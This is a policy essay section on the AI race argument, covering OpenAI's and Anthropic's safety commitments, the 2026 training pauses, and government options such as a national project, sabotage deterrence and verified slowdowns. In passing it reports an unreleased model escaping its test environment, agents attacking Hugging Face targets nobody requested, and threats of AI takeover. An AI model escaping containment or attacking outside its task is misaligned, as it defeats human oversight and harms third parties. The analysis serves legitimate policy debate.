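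## How AI companies apply the argument to their competitors

OpenAI's founders made the race argument about Google in 2015, two years before Sam Altman reportedly warned American officials about China. When the competitor is another American company, the main fear is that it will be careless. A company that races for this reason needs to know how careful both it and its competitors are.

### The founding of OpenAI

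In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If AI was going to be developed anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email appears in *OpenAI email archives from Musk v Altman*, a collection of messages made public through a lawsuit between the two men.

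Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. A month later he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it to empower individuals, with safety as "a first-class requirement". He proposed a board of five to decide how to use the technology for the good of the world when the right use wasn't obvious. In a November email that OpenAI has since published, he added that the board would have to consent before anyone could release technology that might endanger humanity.

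The plan assumed that Google would handle AGI worse than the new organisation would. Altman gave no reason in his first email. Musk's reason came from late-night conversations with Google co-founder Larry Page, who he thought didn't take AI safety seriously enough. Musk also feared what Google's AI company, DeepMind, would do with its power. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes his warning that a DeepMind victory would be "really bad news" because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". The founders therefore worried about both carelessness, which would raise r in the break-even formula, and dictatorship, which would lower v.

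Nobody could have checked either fear in 2015. Page's opinions were some evidence about Google, but no company had yet faced a decision about what to do with a dangerous system. One commenter on the archive thinks it was premature to dismiss Page without trying to talk to him again. Another argues that OpenAI greatly intensified the race when DeepMind had no real competition. This fits the model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a team without competitors has no reason to cut safety. Altman could answer that other companies would have entered eventually, since he had assumed from the start that nobody could stop AI development.

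The same distrust soon divided the founders. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever told Musk that they too wanted to avoid an "AGI dictatorship", so they opposed a structure that would let him become the dictator. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and Musk founded xAI in 2023, each adding a competitor. This history looks like Tan's race, in which each player thinks it is the safer one.

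### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It would therefore stop competing with, and start assisting, any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

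OpenAI's promise to stop competing could have been very valuable, because if two companies are nearly level and one withdraws, the other gains a lead that it can use to work on safety. But OpenAI would decide whether a competitor was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and the Charter gives outsiders no way to challenge that decision. The promise also doesn't apply to careless competitors, the ones the race argument is about, so a company that distrusts all its competitors could keep the promise and never stop racing.

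OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* later cited the clause as one way the company's structure aligned its incentives with a good outcome. But the five principles that Altman (2026) published in *Our principles* in April don't include the promise, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman wrote that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its principles changed, but he didn't mention the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June.

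In the new principles, OpenAI states only a vaguer expectation that it will sometimes need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. The principles appeared when many people in the industry expected AGI within a few years, which is when OpenAI might have had to keep the original promise.

### Anthropic's race to the top

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, explains why a company that worries about AI would build it. He argues that many organisations can build powerful AI, so the danger depends heavily on how they do it. A careful company can develop safety methods that others adopt, publish what it learns about the risks, and make good practices attractive to the people every company wants to hire. He tells new recruits to explain to the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them,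 and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices.

Amodei uses the phrase "Race to the Top" and denies that it means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". But he also makes the ordinary race argument in his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, where he writes that not building AI would deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.

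Anthropic therefore assumes that its competitors are less careful than they should be, but that its example can improve them. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a safety framework of its kind, 11 others have since adopted similar ones, and laws in California, New York and the European Union have drawn on these frameworks. This is good evidence that companies copy each other's documents, but weaker evidence that they would act more carefully in a crisis. We also can't observe how careful they would have been if Anthropic had never existed.

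Amodei acknowledges that the strategy also has a drawback, since a leading safety company speeds up the whole field. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic induces other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He thinks this is a bad trade if even the best safety practices are inadequate. He also cites Amodei's concession that the race to the top works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead. If so, Anthropic could give up some speed and keep much of its influence, and it would need another reason to stay at the very front, such as the need to study the most capable models.

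### Safety rules that depend on competitors

In September 2023 Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework that matched precautions to the capabilities of its models. GovAI explains that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, ended that commitment. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally. An appendix explains how Anthropic's plans for "highly capable" models depend on competitors. These are models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

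| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed to make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong safety case | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
| A competitor has a better protection that Anthropic could match at no greater cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
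| A close competitor is careless, or Anthropic can't tell | No commitment to delay |

In the first row, Anthropic promises to use its lead to delay. The last row, which is inferred from what the appendix omits, describes a close race with a careless competitor, probably the most dangerous case. Anthropic has to delay only when it has clear or strong evidence, so it can also continue when it is uncertain about competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), which took effect in July, still includes the appendix.

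Anthropic justifies the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this hasn't happened yet. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

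The argument is sound if competitors are considerably more dangerous. Suppose two companies are level, and one that pauses alone halves both its chance of building first and its own misalignment risk. Suppose it also values a competitor's safe win almost as much as its own (v = 0.95). If the competitor is exactly as dangerous as the company would be in a race, the company should pause alone when its misalignment risk in a race is above about 9%. If the competitor is more than about 1.6 times as dangerous, the company should race however high that risk is. The decision may therefore depend on a fairly small difference in safety that neither company can measure and each has a commercial reason to exaggerate.

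The policy includes some protection against this. If Anthropic decides that the industry is imposing a high level of risk, and justifies continuing partly by pointing to other companies' systems, it must explain in a report how its safety measures compare with theirs. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. But Anthropic would still be comparing its own private evidence with what it can learn about competitors from outside.

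Critics have focused on the broken promise. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi treats the change as a question of trust because Anthropic dropped its commitment not to proceed when doing so would be dangerous. He notes that Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the change, wasn't at Anthropic when it made the original commitments and thinks such specific commitments are a mistake.

Commenters on the forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagree about whether earlier versions promised a pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic mostly settles this in version 3.0, which says the earlier policy applied "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". Anthropic can reasonably argue that openly changing a promise is better than leaving it in place and breaking it later. But competitors and governments now have less reason to rely on its remaining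 promises, including those in the appendix.

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

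This rule is easier to check than Anthropic's because releases are public. It also makes more sense for misuse than for misalignment. If anyone can already use a competitor's model to plan an attack, a safeguard on OpenAI's model prevents less harm. But a misaligned model at one company doesn't make a misaligned model at another less dangerous, since either could escape.

### The pauses of 2026

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had promised to slow down alone, but both did so in 2026. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported the first OpenAI pause in August, and OpenAI gave the dates in its September post *Path to Astra*. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* describes what OpenAI later said about its September pause. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) covers a cancelled release, citing the *Wall Street Journal*. UA.News'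 *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) gives the fullest account of Anthropic's delay.

| Company and month | What it stopped | Reason | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models | An unreleased model had escaped its test environment | Two weeks, and until 28 August for its largest planned run |
| OpenAI, September | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | Safety and security work | Until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press |
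| OpenAI, September | The planned release of a successor to GPT-6 Astra, its leading model | Worse results in safety tests | No fixed period |
| Anthropic, November | The main training run for its next model | To improve security and alignment | At least six weeks, to January |

Anthropic had also halted outside hacking tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks in the summer, as it announced in August in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. Amodei says no incident caused the November delay, and that Anthropic will extend it if security hasn't improved enough by January. The company moved dozens of engineers from capabilities work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers to make them harder to steal.

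*Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic introduced a 14-day waiting period before a new frontier model can help develop later ones. The wait, which doesn't apply to safety research, is meant to give people time to study the model first. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which suggests he would accept a longer delay if his competitors had to accept it too.

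OpenAI says its September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage, but no public evidence shows that OpenAI or Anthropic has permanently lost its position. Their models were tied for first on Epoch's index in late October, after OpenAI's pauses. But the index measures released models, and the companies had probably done most of the training for those before the pauses began, so any loss might not appear until the next generation comes out.

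Google kept releasing models in the meantime. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to Amodei's proposals, counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November and repeats Google's claim that the last of them ranked first on an index of coding agents. The releases show that at least one strong competitor was still advancing, but Google must have started work on these models long before Anthropic's delay, so their success isn't evidence of how much the delay set Anthropic back.

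Investors had also had little time to react. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its stock market flotation on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's announcement. If the delay proves expensive, shareholders may make it harder for the company to delay again.

These cases are a weak test of what happens when one company slows down by itself. The pauses were short, and Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research, which Amodei expects to make up for some of the lost time. The two companies also slowed within a few months of each other, so neither faced a main competitor that kept going at full speed throughout. Still, a company can evidently stop important work for a few weeks without its position immediately collapsing. A six-week delay would be far more serious if it recurred with every new model, because the leading American companies are, according to Amodei, rarely more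 than a few months apart.

### Calls to slow down together

By September both companies were asking others to join them in being cautious. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, relays a Bloomberg report that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause with staff, which OpenAI might coordinate with rival laboratories. Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* the next day. The essay links to a July open letter called "Pacing the Frontier".

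Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he thought this could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets nobody had asked them to attack, also alarmed him. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of more capable agents could take over much of the internet.

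He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers now need to study. With current models, he believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. This is far longer than any company has paused alone. He proposes three steps:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
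- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. In effect, Amodei was asking for a conditional slowdown, in which the evaluators would supply the evidence about competitors that Anthropic's own policy requires. In 2024 he had supported democracies having a lead over China, and he still wanted to keep that lead through chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation.

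Altman agreed that the industry should pace the frontier and said OpenAI would let in evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from the public. Holding them back would do little about a misaligned model inside a laboratory. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had cited Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, and had implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

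Zuckerberg's position is reasonable if every company delays when it should. But a company can't tell from outside whether a competitor delayed long enough, and the race argument gives each company a reason to assume that its competitors didn't.

By late November OpenAI had its own plan. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories agree not to pass a common level of capability until they can monitor their models better. One measure of capability would be perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the next piece of text. Exame points out that perplexity would be hard to use as a rule, because laboratories test on different data and because training after the main run can make a model more capable without changing its perplexity. Pachocki therefore wants to combine several measures.

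On 30 November Altman and Brockman endorsed the idea. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control of its future, and that every leading laboratory should be willing to say the same. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. In the second part of his essay, published a few hours earlier, Amodei instead wanted a law under which public agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block dangerous ones. A law would better reassure a company that its competitors were also slowing down, though it would bind only companies within its jurisdiction.

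Both plans come from companies that are already ahead. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the company winning the race decide its pace. Freedom Bunker reports a related complaint from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil. He thinks that rules only large companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from new competitors, and that Amodei says too little about who would control the regulators.

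These objections are good reasons to have someone other than the companies write and enforce the rules, but they don't show that slowing down would be a mistake. A rule that keeps competitors from overtaking the leading company may well benefit that company, but it could still reduce the risk.

### Whether the companies' own accidents weaken their case

OpenAI and Anthropic both justify developing frontier AI partly by their concern for safety. Both companies' models have also attacked systems outside a test. If careful companies can't contain today's models, it is less clear that the world is safer if they lead AI development.

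Amodei says the Hugging Face attack was a warning about the whole industry. Similar but less severe incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, and he wants every leading company to act as if the attack had been its own. He says careful choices can make the risks very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. OpenAI points to its pauses and asks for shared standards, because it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. It still believes it must keep building more capable AI.

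Zvi finds the promise to stop unconvincing because Amodei doesn't explain why he believes that Anthropic can build AI safely, or how he would find out if he were wrong. The promise also has the same weakness as the old commitment to pause, which is that Anthropic would have to keep it when it had the most to lose by stopping. Anthropic has already dropped one such commitment because of its competitors.

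The incidents should raise our estimate of the misalignment risk at every leading company, including those that haven't reported any. They are much weaker evidence of which company is the most careful, because a company that watches its models closely and publishes what it finds will look worse than one that doesn't monitor them. So the incidents don't refute Anthropic's belief that it is safer than its competitors, but they weaken the case for racing unless the difference is large. In the example of two companies level in the race, a rise in both companies' risk from 5% to 15% would make pausing alone better than racing if they were equally careful, but racing would still be better if the competitor were twice as dangerous.

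Outside evaluators who worked in several companies could help measure that difference. Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with them, and the White House accord encourages similar arrangements elsewhere. But according to Zvi, the companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. Competition makes companies want to know how careful their rivals are, but it also makes them reluctant to let anyone check how careful they are themselves.

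## Choosing between a national race, a government project and conditional slowing

A government that fears both misaligned AI and its rival has four main options. It can back a national race, in which private companies compete to build AGI with public help and few restrictions. It can set up a government project to build AGI, led or controlled by the state and often compared to the Manhattan Project. It can also slow down alone or choose conditional slowing.

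The break-even calculation covered only racing and slowing alone, and it left out war. A government comparing all four options has to consider at least these effects:

| Option | Lead over the rival | Home misalignment risk | Rival's conduct | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National race | Longer, unless imitation and theft cancel the gain | Higher | More reason to hurry | Higher, especially near the end |
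| Government project | Longer if pooled chips and better security outweigh the disruption | Lower if leaders use their power to stop, otherwise higher | Strongest reason to hurry | Probably the highest |
| Slowing alone | Shorter | Lower | May relax, or may try to overtake | Lower at first, higher if the rival comes close to winning |
| Conditional slowing | Similar if both comply, shorter if the rival cheats | Lower | Restrained if checks work | Lower, apart from disputes over cheating |

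Some measures, such as tighter chip controls, fit all three strategies because they lengthen the lead without making domestic developers build faster. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government planning to slow down could have imposed the same restrictions, although Beijing would probably have seen them as part of a race.

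### A race between private companies

American policy is closest to a national race. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counts 103 recommendations in the plan, which the White House called a roadmap to win the race.

A private race is attractive mainly because no single organisation controls the technology, so anyone who wanted to misuse it would have to worry about the others. Its main weakness is that nobody can use the national lead to slow down, because a company that stopped alone would fall behind its American competitors before a foreign rival caught up.

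Experts disagree about whether a fast race makes war more likely. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period in which each country is unsure how close the other is to AGI, and that a faster, more transparent race would shorten that period. Miles Brundage replies in the same volume that speed is the danger, because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument seems to support transparency more than speed, since racing countries have strong reasons to hide their progress.

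Rendall and colleagues also worry that a weaker state losing ground might let AI decide when to launch nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating such decisions.

### What a government project would look like

The best-known official proposal came from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which in 2024 asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted the Defense Department to give AI supplies its highest priority rating, which moves an order to the front of the queue. Neither measure concerns safety. The companies could have stayed separate, so the proposal resembles a very well-funded national race despite the comparison with the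 Manhattan Project.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes something closer to a single project. He expects the American government to become deeply involved by 2027 or 2028 because he thinks no start-up can handle superintelligence. The leading companies would merge their efforts more or less voluntarily, Congress would provide trillions of dollars for chips and electricity, and a core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He compares this to the Defense Department's relationship with contractors such as Boeing, so the state would direct the work without necessarily owning the laboratories.

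Supporters of a government project claim it would have three advantages. Intelligence agencies could protect the models much better than companies can. Merging the companies would remove the domestic competition that prevents any one of them from stopping. And a single chain of command could order a pause, as Aschenbrenner wants it to do when the danger is greatest.

The third gain depends on who runs the project. A government that started it to win the race would find it hard to stop, much as the Manhattan Project continued after the fear of a German bomb had gone. Secrecy would make stopping even harder, because outside scientists couldn't see the test results and object. Katzke and Futerman add that extreme security might deter the best researchers, and that putting the work in one place would make it easier to destroy in a single attack.

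Suppose the misalignment risk in an ordinary race is 30%, and that a government project lowers it to 20% and raises the chance of building first from 90% to 95%. With the other inputs at their base values, the expected value rises from 0.65 to 0.77. If a war would be as bad as losing control, an extra 16% chance of war would cancel the gain. If the project also made a home victory worth 0.9 instead of 1, because somebody might use the AI to seize power, an extra 6% chance of war would cancel it. So a project can still be the better choice if one of these dangers increases moderately, but not if both do.

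In 2024 Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group, considered whether the West should merge its AGI projects into one. They thought a merger would concentrate power, and that its effects on security and on the race with China could be good or bad. A single project would be easier to guard, for example, but China would have more reason to attack it. They leaned against merging, without much confidence.

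Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a project that the US and other democracies would sponsor and oversee together. Such a project would be more likely than regulated private companies to have a monopoly on AGI, which could reduce racing and leave more time to deal with misalignment. It would also be more practical than a UN-led project but less likely to include China, so the most important race might continue.

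A government could get much of the benefit of a single project without merging the companies. If the law made every American company wait the same 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, as Amodei proposes, none of them would fall behind its American rivals by waiting. The government could also require all of them to meet the same security standard. These rules would concentrate power less than a single project would, but they wouldn't pool the companies' chips.

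### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman criticise the case for a government project by working out what a supporter's own assumptions imply. They take no position on how likely humans are to lose control of superintelligence.

Superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage only if it improved too quickly for other states to keep up and could defeat nuclear deterrents. States that put their own survival first would race for it only if they understood that it could give them this advantage. If China didn't understand this, the United States would have no opponent in the race.

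These assumptions imply a risk of preventive war. If China knew that an American project would soon leave it defenceless, it might decide that attacking the data centres was safer than waiting. It might use hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the United States would keep its own response limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for America to avoid this danger:

- China doesn't realise what superintelligence could do, in which case America had no reason to race.
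- America hides its progress, which is unlikely because such a project needs so much electricity, equipment and staff.
- China thinks it has a good chance of winning, which means the race is close and America has no spare time for safety.

If China can steal the models, a government project won't put America far ahead, but if China can't steal them, it has more reason to attack.

A defender of racing can most easily dispute the claim that China would attack an American project. America can have a reason to race even if China is unsure about superintelligence, but China would have to be fairly sure before it risked a nuclear war. Suppose Beijing thinks an attack would stop the project for good but has a 40% chance of starting a nuclear war, which it considers as bad as American domination. It should attack only if it thinks the chance of domination is above 40%. If the attack would stop the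 project only half the time, the threshold rises to 57%. Governments have often held back from such attacks. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, before it had a bomb, and decided against it.

The defence is weaker near the end of a race, when Beijing's estimate would presumably rise and when Aschenbrenner wants to pause for safety work. A six-month pause would give China six more months in which it could see that America was about to win and could still prevent it. He might answer that a visible pause would reassure Beijing, but that would work only if China believed the project's leaders meant to share power afterwards.

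Katzke and Futerman then argue that if the assumption of a decisive advantage is right, loss of control would be both worse and more likely. An AI that can defeat the world's armies could also defeat its makers. To get so far ahead of every other system, it would probably have to improve too fast for researchers to adapt their methods of control in time.

A defender can accept this and still say that the authors haven't shown that the risk exceeds the break-even level. Assuming a decisive advantage also raises that level, because it makes a rival's victory worse. If v falls from 0.3 to 0, the break-even risk in the base case rises from 40% to 50%. A stronger belief in decisive advantage therefore raises both the risk of racing and the risk a country should accept, and we can't tell from the argument alone which rises more.

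The third part of the trap is that the few people who controlled an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans that America had over other countries. Katzke and Futerman think democracy would be unlikely to survive even an American victory, since a race means building the system quickly, secretly and without public input. A defender of the race can fairly reply that courts and legislatures would have some chance of restraining an American project and none of restraining a Chinese one, but must then explain what the restraints would be. Aschenbrenner's hope that Americans can rely on the wisdom of their Constitution's framers is not much of an explanation, because the framers assumed that a government would need many people to carry out its orders.

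The paper also gives an example in which a country should build superintelligence. The United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20% chance that China will build if it doesn't. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it should build. An agreement could change that decision by lowering the chance that China builds to below 10%. Katzke and Futerman's argument is therefore more convincing against people who call racing necessary without seriously considering an agreement than against someone who has considered one and concluded that China would cheat.

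### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Countries could also restrain each other without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, describes one way this could happen, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state made an aggressive bid to dominate the others with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They could start by spying on it and secretly spoiling its training runs, then hack its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb them. Since each state would expect this, none would gain by trying.

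To keep such a system stable, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states make clear what would trigger each response, build their data centres far from cities, and let rivals see enough of their work to avoid false alarms. The system is attractive because it can work without trust, as long as each state fears its rival's superintelligence and has some means of stopping it.

It is doubtful that this kind of deterrence would work. Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment for using a bomb, which everyone can see. With AI, a state would have to act before the harm happened, based on its own judgement of how close the rival was. It could see a new data centre but not a better training method, and a company automating its research would look much like one serving its customers. The state might be too late if it waited for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary commercial project if it acted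 early.

Sabotage also usually delays a project rather than ending it. The Stuxnet computer worm destroyed roughly a thousand Iranian centrifuges around 2010, but Iran later installed many more. An AI project might have to be sabotaged again every few months, while its defenders learned from each attack.

States would also try to escape the threat of attack. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to avert an attack on an AGI project into three groups: protecting it, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring the potential attacker. The first two would undermine deterrence by sabotage, because a well-hidden and heavily defended project is harder to attack. But threats of retaliation are hard to make credible when the victim can't tell who corrupted a training run.

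The possibility of sabotage probably makes a last-minute dash for superintelligence riskier. But two governments that rely on sabotage must live with frequent attacks and constant suspicion, which gives them a good reason to look for an agreement. Mueller's third approach, reassurance, leads to conditional slowing.

### What a conditional slowdown has to verify

The strongest public offers to slow down together have come from people inside the companies. Besides Amodei, Altman and their colleagues, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter in July 2026. According to the Institute for Progress, they asked the American government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. Neither the American nor the Chinese government seems to have publicly offered to slow down if the other does.

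If one of them did, each country would need to check several things about the other:

| What it needs to know | How it could find out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Where the AI chips are | Sales records, satellite images, visits to data centres | Smuggled chips and secret factories |
| What the chips are doing | Inspectors, power readings, monitoring built into the chips | Training and ordinary use can look alike |
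| Whether forbidden research continues | Whistleblowers, audits, espionage | A small team is easy to hide |
| How capable unreleased models are | Outside evaluators inside the laboratories | Access could expose secrets |

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) sets out a detailed draft agreement along these lines. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limited the number of calculations anyone could use to train a model. Inspectors would track AI chips and check their use. The agreement would also ban research that advanced towards superintelligence or made violations harder to detect. People would keep access to today's AI. Scher and colleagues think these measures would be enough if governments adopted them now, but admit that better training methods could weaken them and that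 the political will doesn't yet exist.

Whether inspection is practical depends on how easily inspectors can separate dangerous work from everything else. Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because an inspection has to reveal enough to prove that a country is complying, but not so much that it endangers the country's security. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general fails this test because armies and businesses use it so widely. They are more hopeful about inspecting projects to build superintelligence, which would need enormous data centres and wouldn't yet be part of the economy.

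Vaynman herself is less optimistic. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, she and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are often identical. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies to enforce standards, such as special hardware or watermarks, that make military systems recognisable. Companies would join to keep access to valuable markets. The cartel might reduce the risk of war, but it would do little about a misaligned model in a civilian laboratory.

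The distinction Katzke and Futerman rely on is becoming harder to draw now that companies use their ordinary models to help build the next ones. A workable agreement would probably have to cover all large collections of AI chips, including those that mostly serve customers. That would be intrusive and expensive, but perhaps no more intrusive or expensive than the race.

Inspectors can miss some violations as long as they discover a secret project before it succeeds. If they have a 20% chance each month of discovering a project, they would discover 93% of those that need a year but only 49% of those that need three months. This is a strong reason to begin a slowdown while AGI is still some way off, because the same inspectors become less useful as the time needed to build it shrinks.

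Many Americans doubt that any inspection would be enough. The National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2026) argues that China has a history of taking the benefits of trade agreements while using its power to stop anyone from enforcing its obligations. Agreements then restrict the United States more than China, because American law enforces them. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports the same worry.

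This is a good argument against exchanging promises, but a weaker one against a conditional slowdown. American restraint could end automatically if China refused an inspection, so America would lose only the time it took to notice. The incentives also differ from those in trade, where a country can get richer by cheating on a tariff, because a country that secretly builds an AI it can't control endangers itself. That would deter China only if its leaders believed the danger was real.

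The two sides would also have to agree on their relative positions. China might reject a deal that stops both sides today, because America would keep its lead, and Congress might reject one that lets China catch up first. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

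### Two proposals for slowing down

The AI Futures Project followed *AI 2027* with *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In this scenario, the United States and China make a verified deal that bans runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. The countries use the extra time to solve alignment, spread the power of AI widely and keep their decisions reversible. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the researchers believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026).

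In Plan A, the economy grows at an extraordinary rate despite the slowdown, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans do paid work. This makes the plan more attractive to governments that want the benefits of AI, but harder to enforce. For more than a decade, inspectors would have to allow very powerful AI while stopping the small further steps that could start an intelligence explosion, and both governments would have to keep the agreement through several changes of leadership.

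MacAskill (2026), in *Idea*, asks for much less at first. He wants experts to define in advance a threshold that marks the start of an intelligence explosion. Once a panel confirmed that AI had crossed it, the United States would pause frontier development for one month and call an international convention. Delegates could use advanced AI to help them deliberate. They would discuss misalignment, how to keep democracy after governments have automated their armies, who may claim resources in space, and how to treat digital minds that might have feelings.

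The pause would be unilateral, so the proposal doesn't depend on China agreeing first. Its downside would also be small. Suppose a month's delay lowered America's chance of building first from 90% to 87%, and the misalignment risk under racing was 30%. In the base case, the pause would be worthwhile if it removed only about 6% of that risk.

One month is very little time to negotiate a treaty. The Bretton Woods conference of 1944, which founded the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, took three weeks, but officials had spent about two years preparing for it. MacAskill's convention would need similar preparation, including tested methods of inspection, before anyone crossed the threshold. It would also meet when cheating was most dangerous, because a secret project might need only a few months to succeed.

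| | Plan A | The convention |
|---|---|---|
| When restraint begins | Before an intelligence explosion | When one starts |
| Who must agree at first | The United States and China | The United States |
| Length of the slowdown | More than a decade | One month, unless the convention extends it |
| Biggest weakness | Needs lasting political agreement and demanding inspections | Leaves little time to negotiate or catch cheating |

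The proposals are compatible. A government could prepare for the convention now and use the same inspection technology if a longer agreement became possible.

### What governments did in 2026

The Trump administration spent most of the year rejecting a slowdown. After Amodei called for one in September, Trump said that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. On 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. The Associated Press described it as an agreement by the companies to police themselves. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary, cannot be enforced in court and sets no pace for development. Outside auditors could still be useful later, because an international agreement would need people experienced in checking laboratories.

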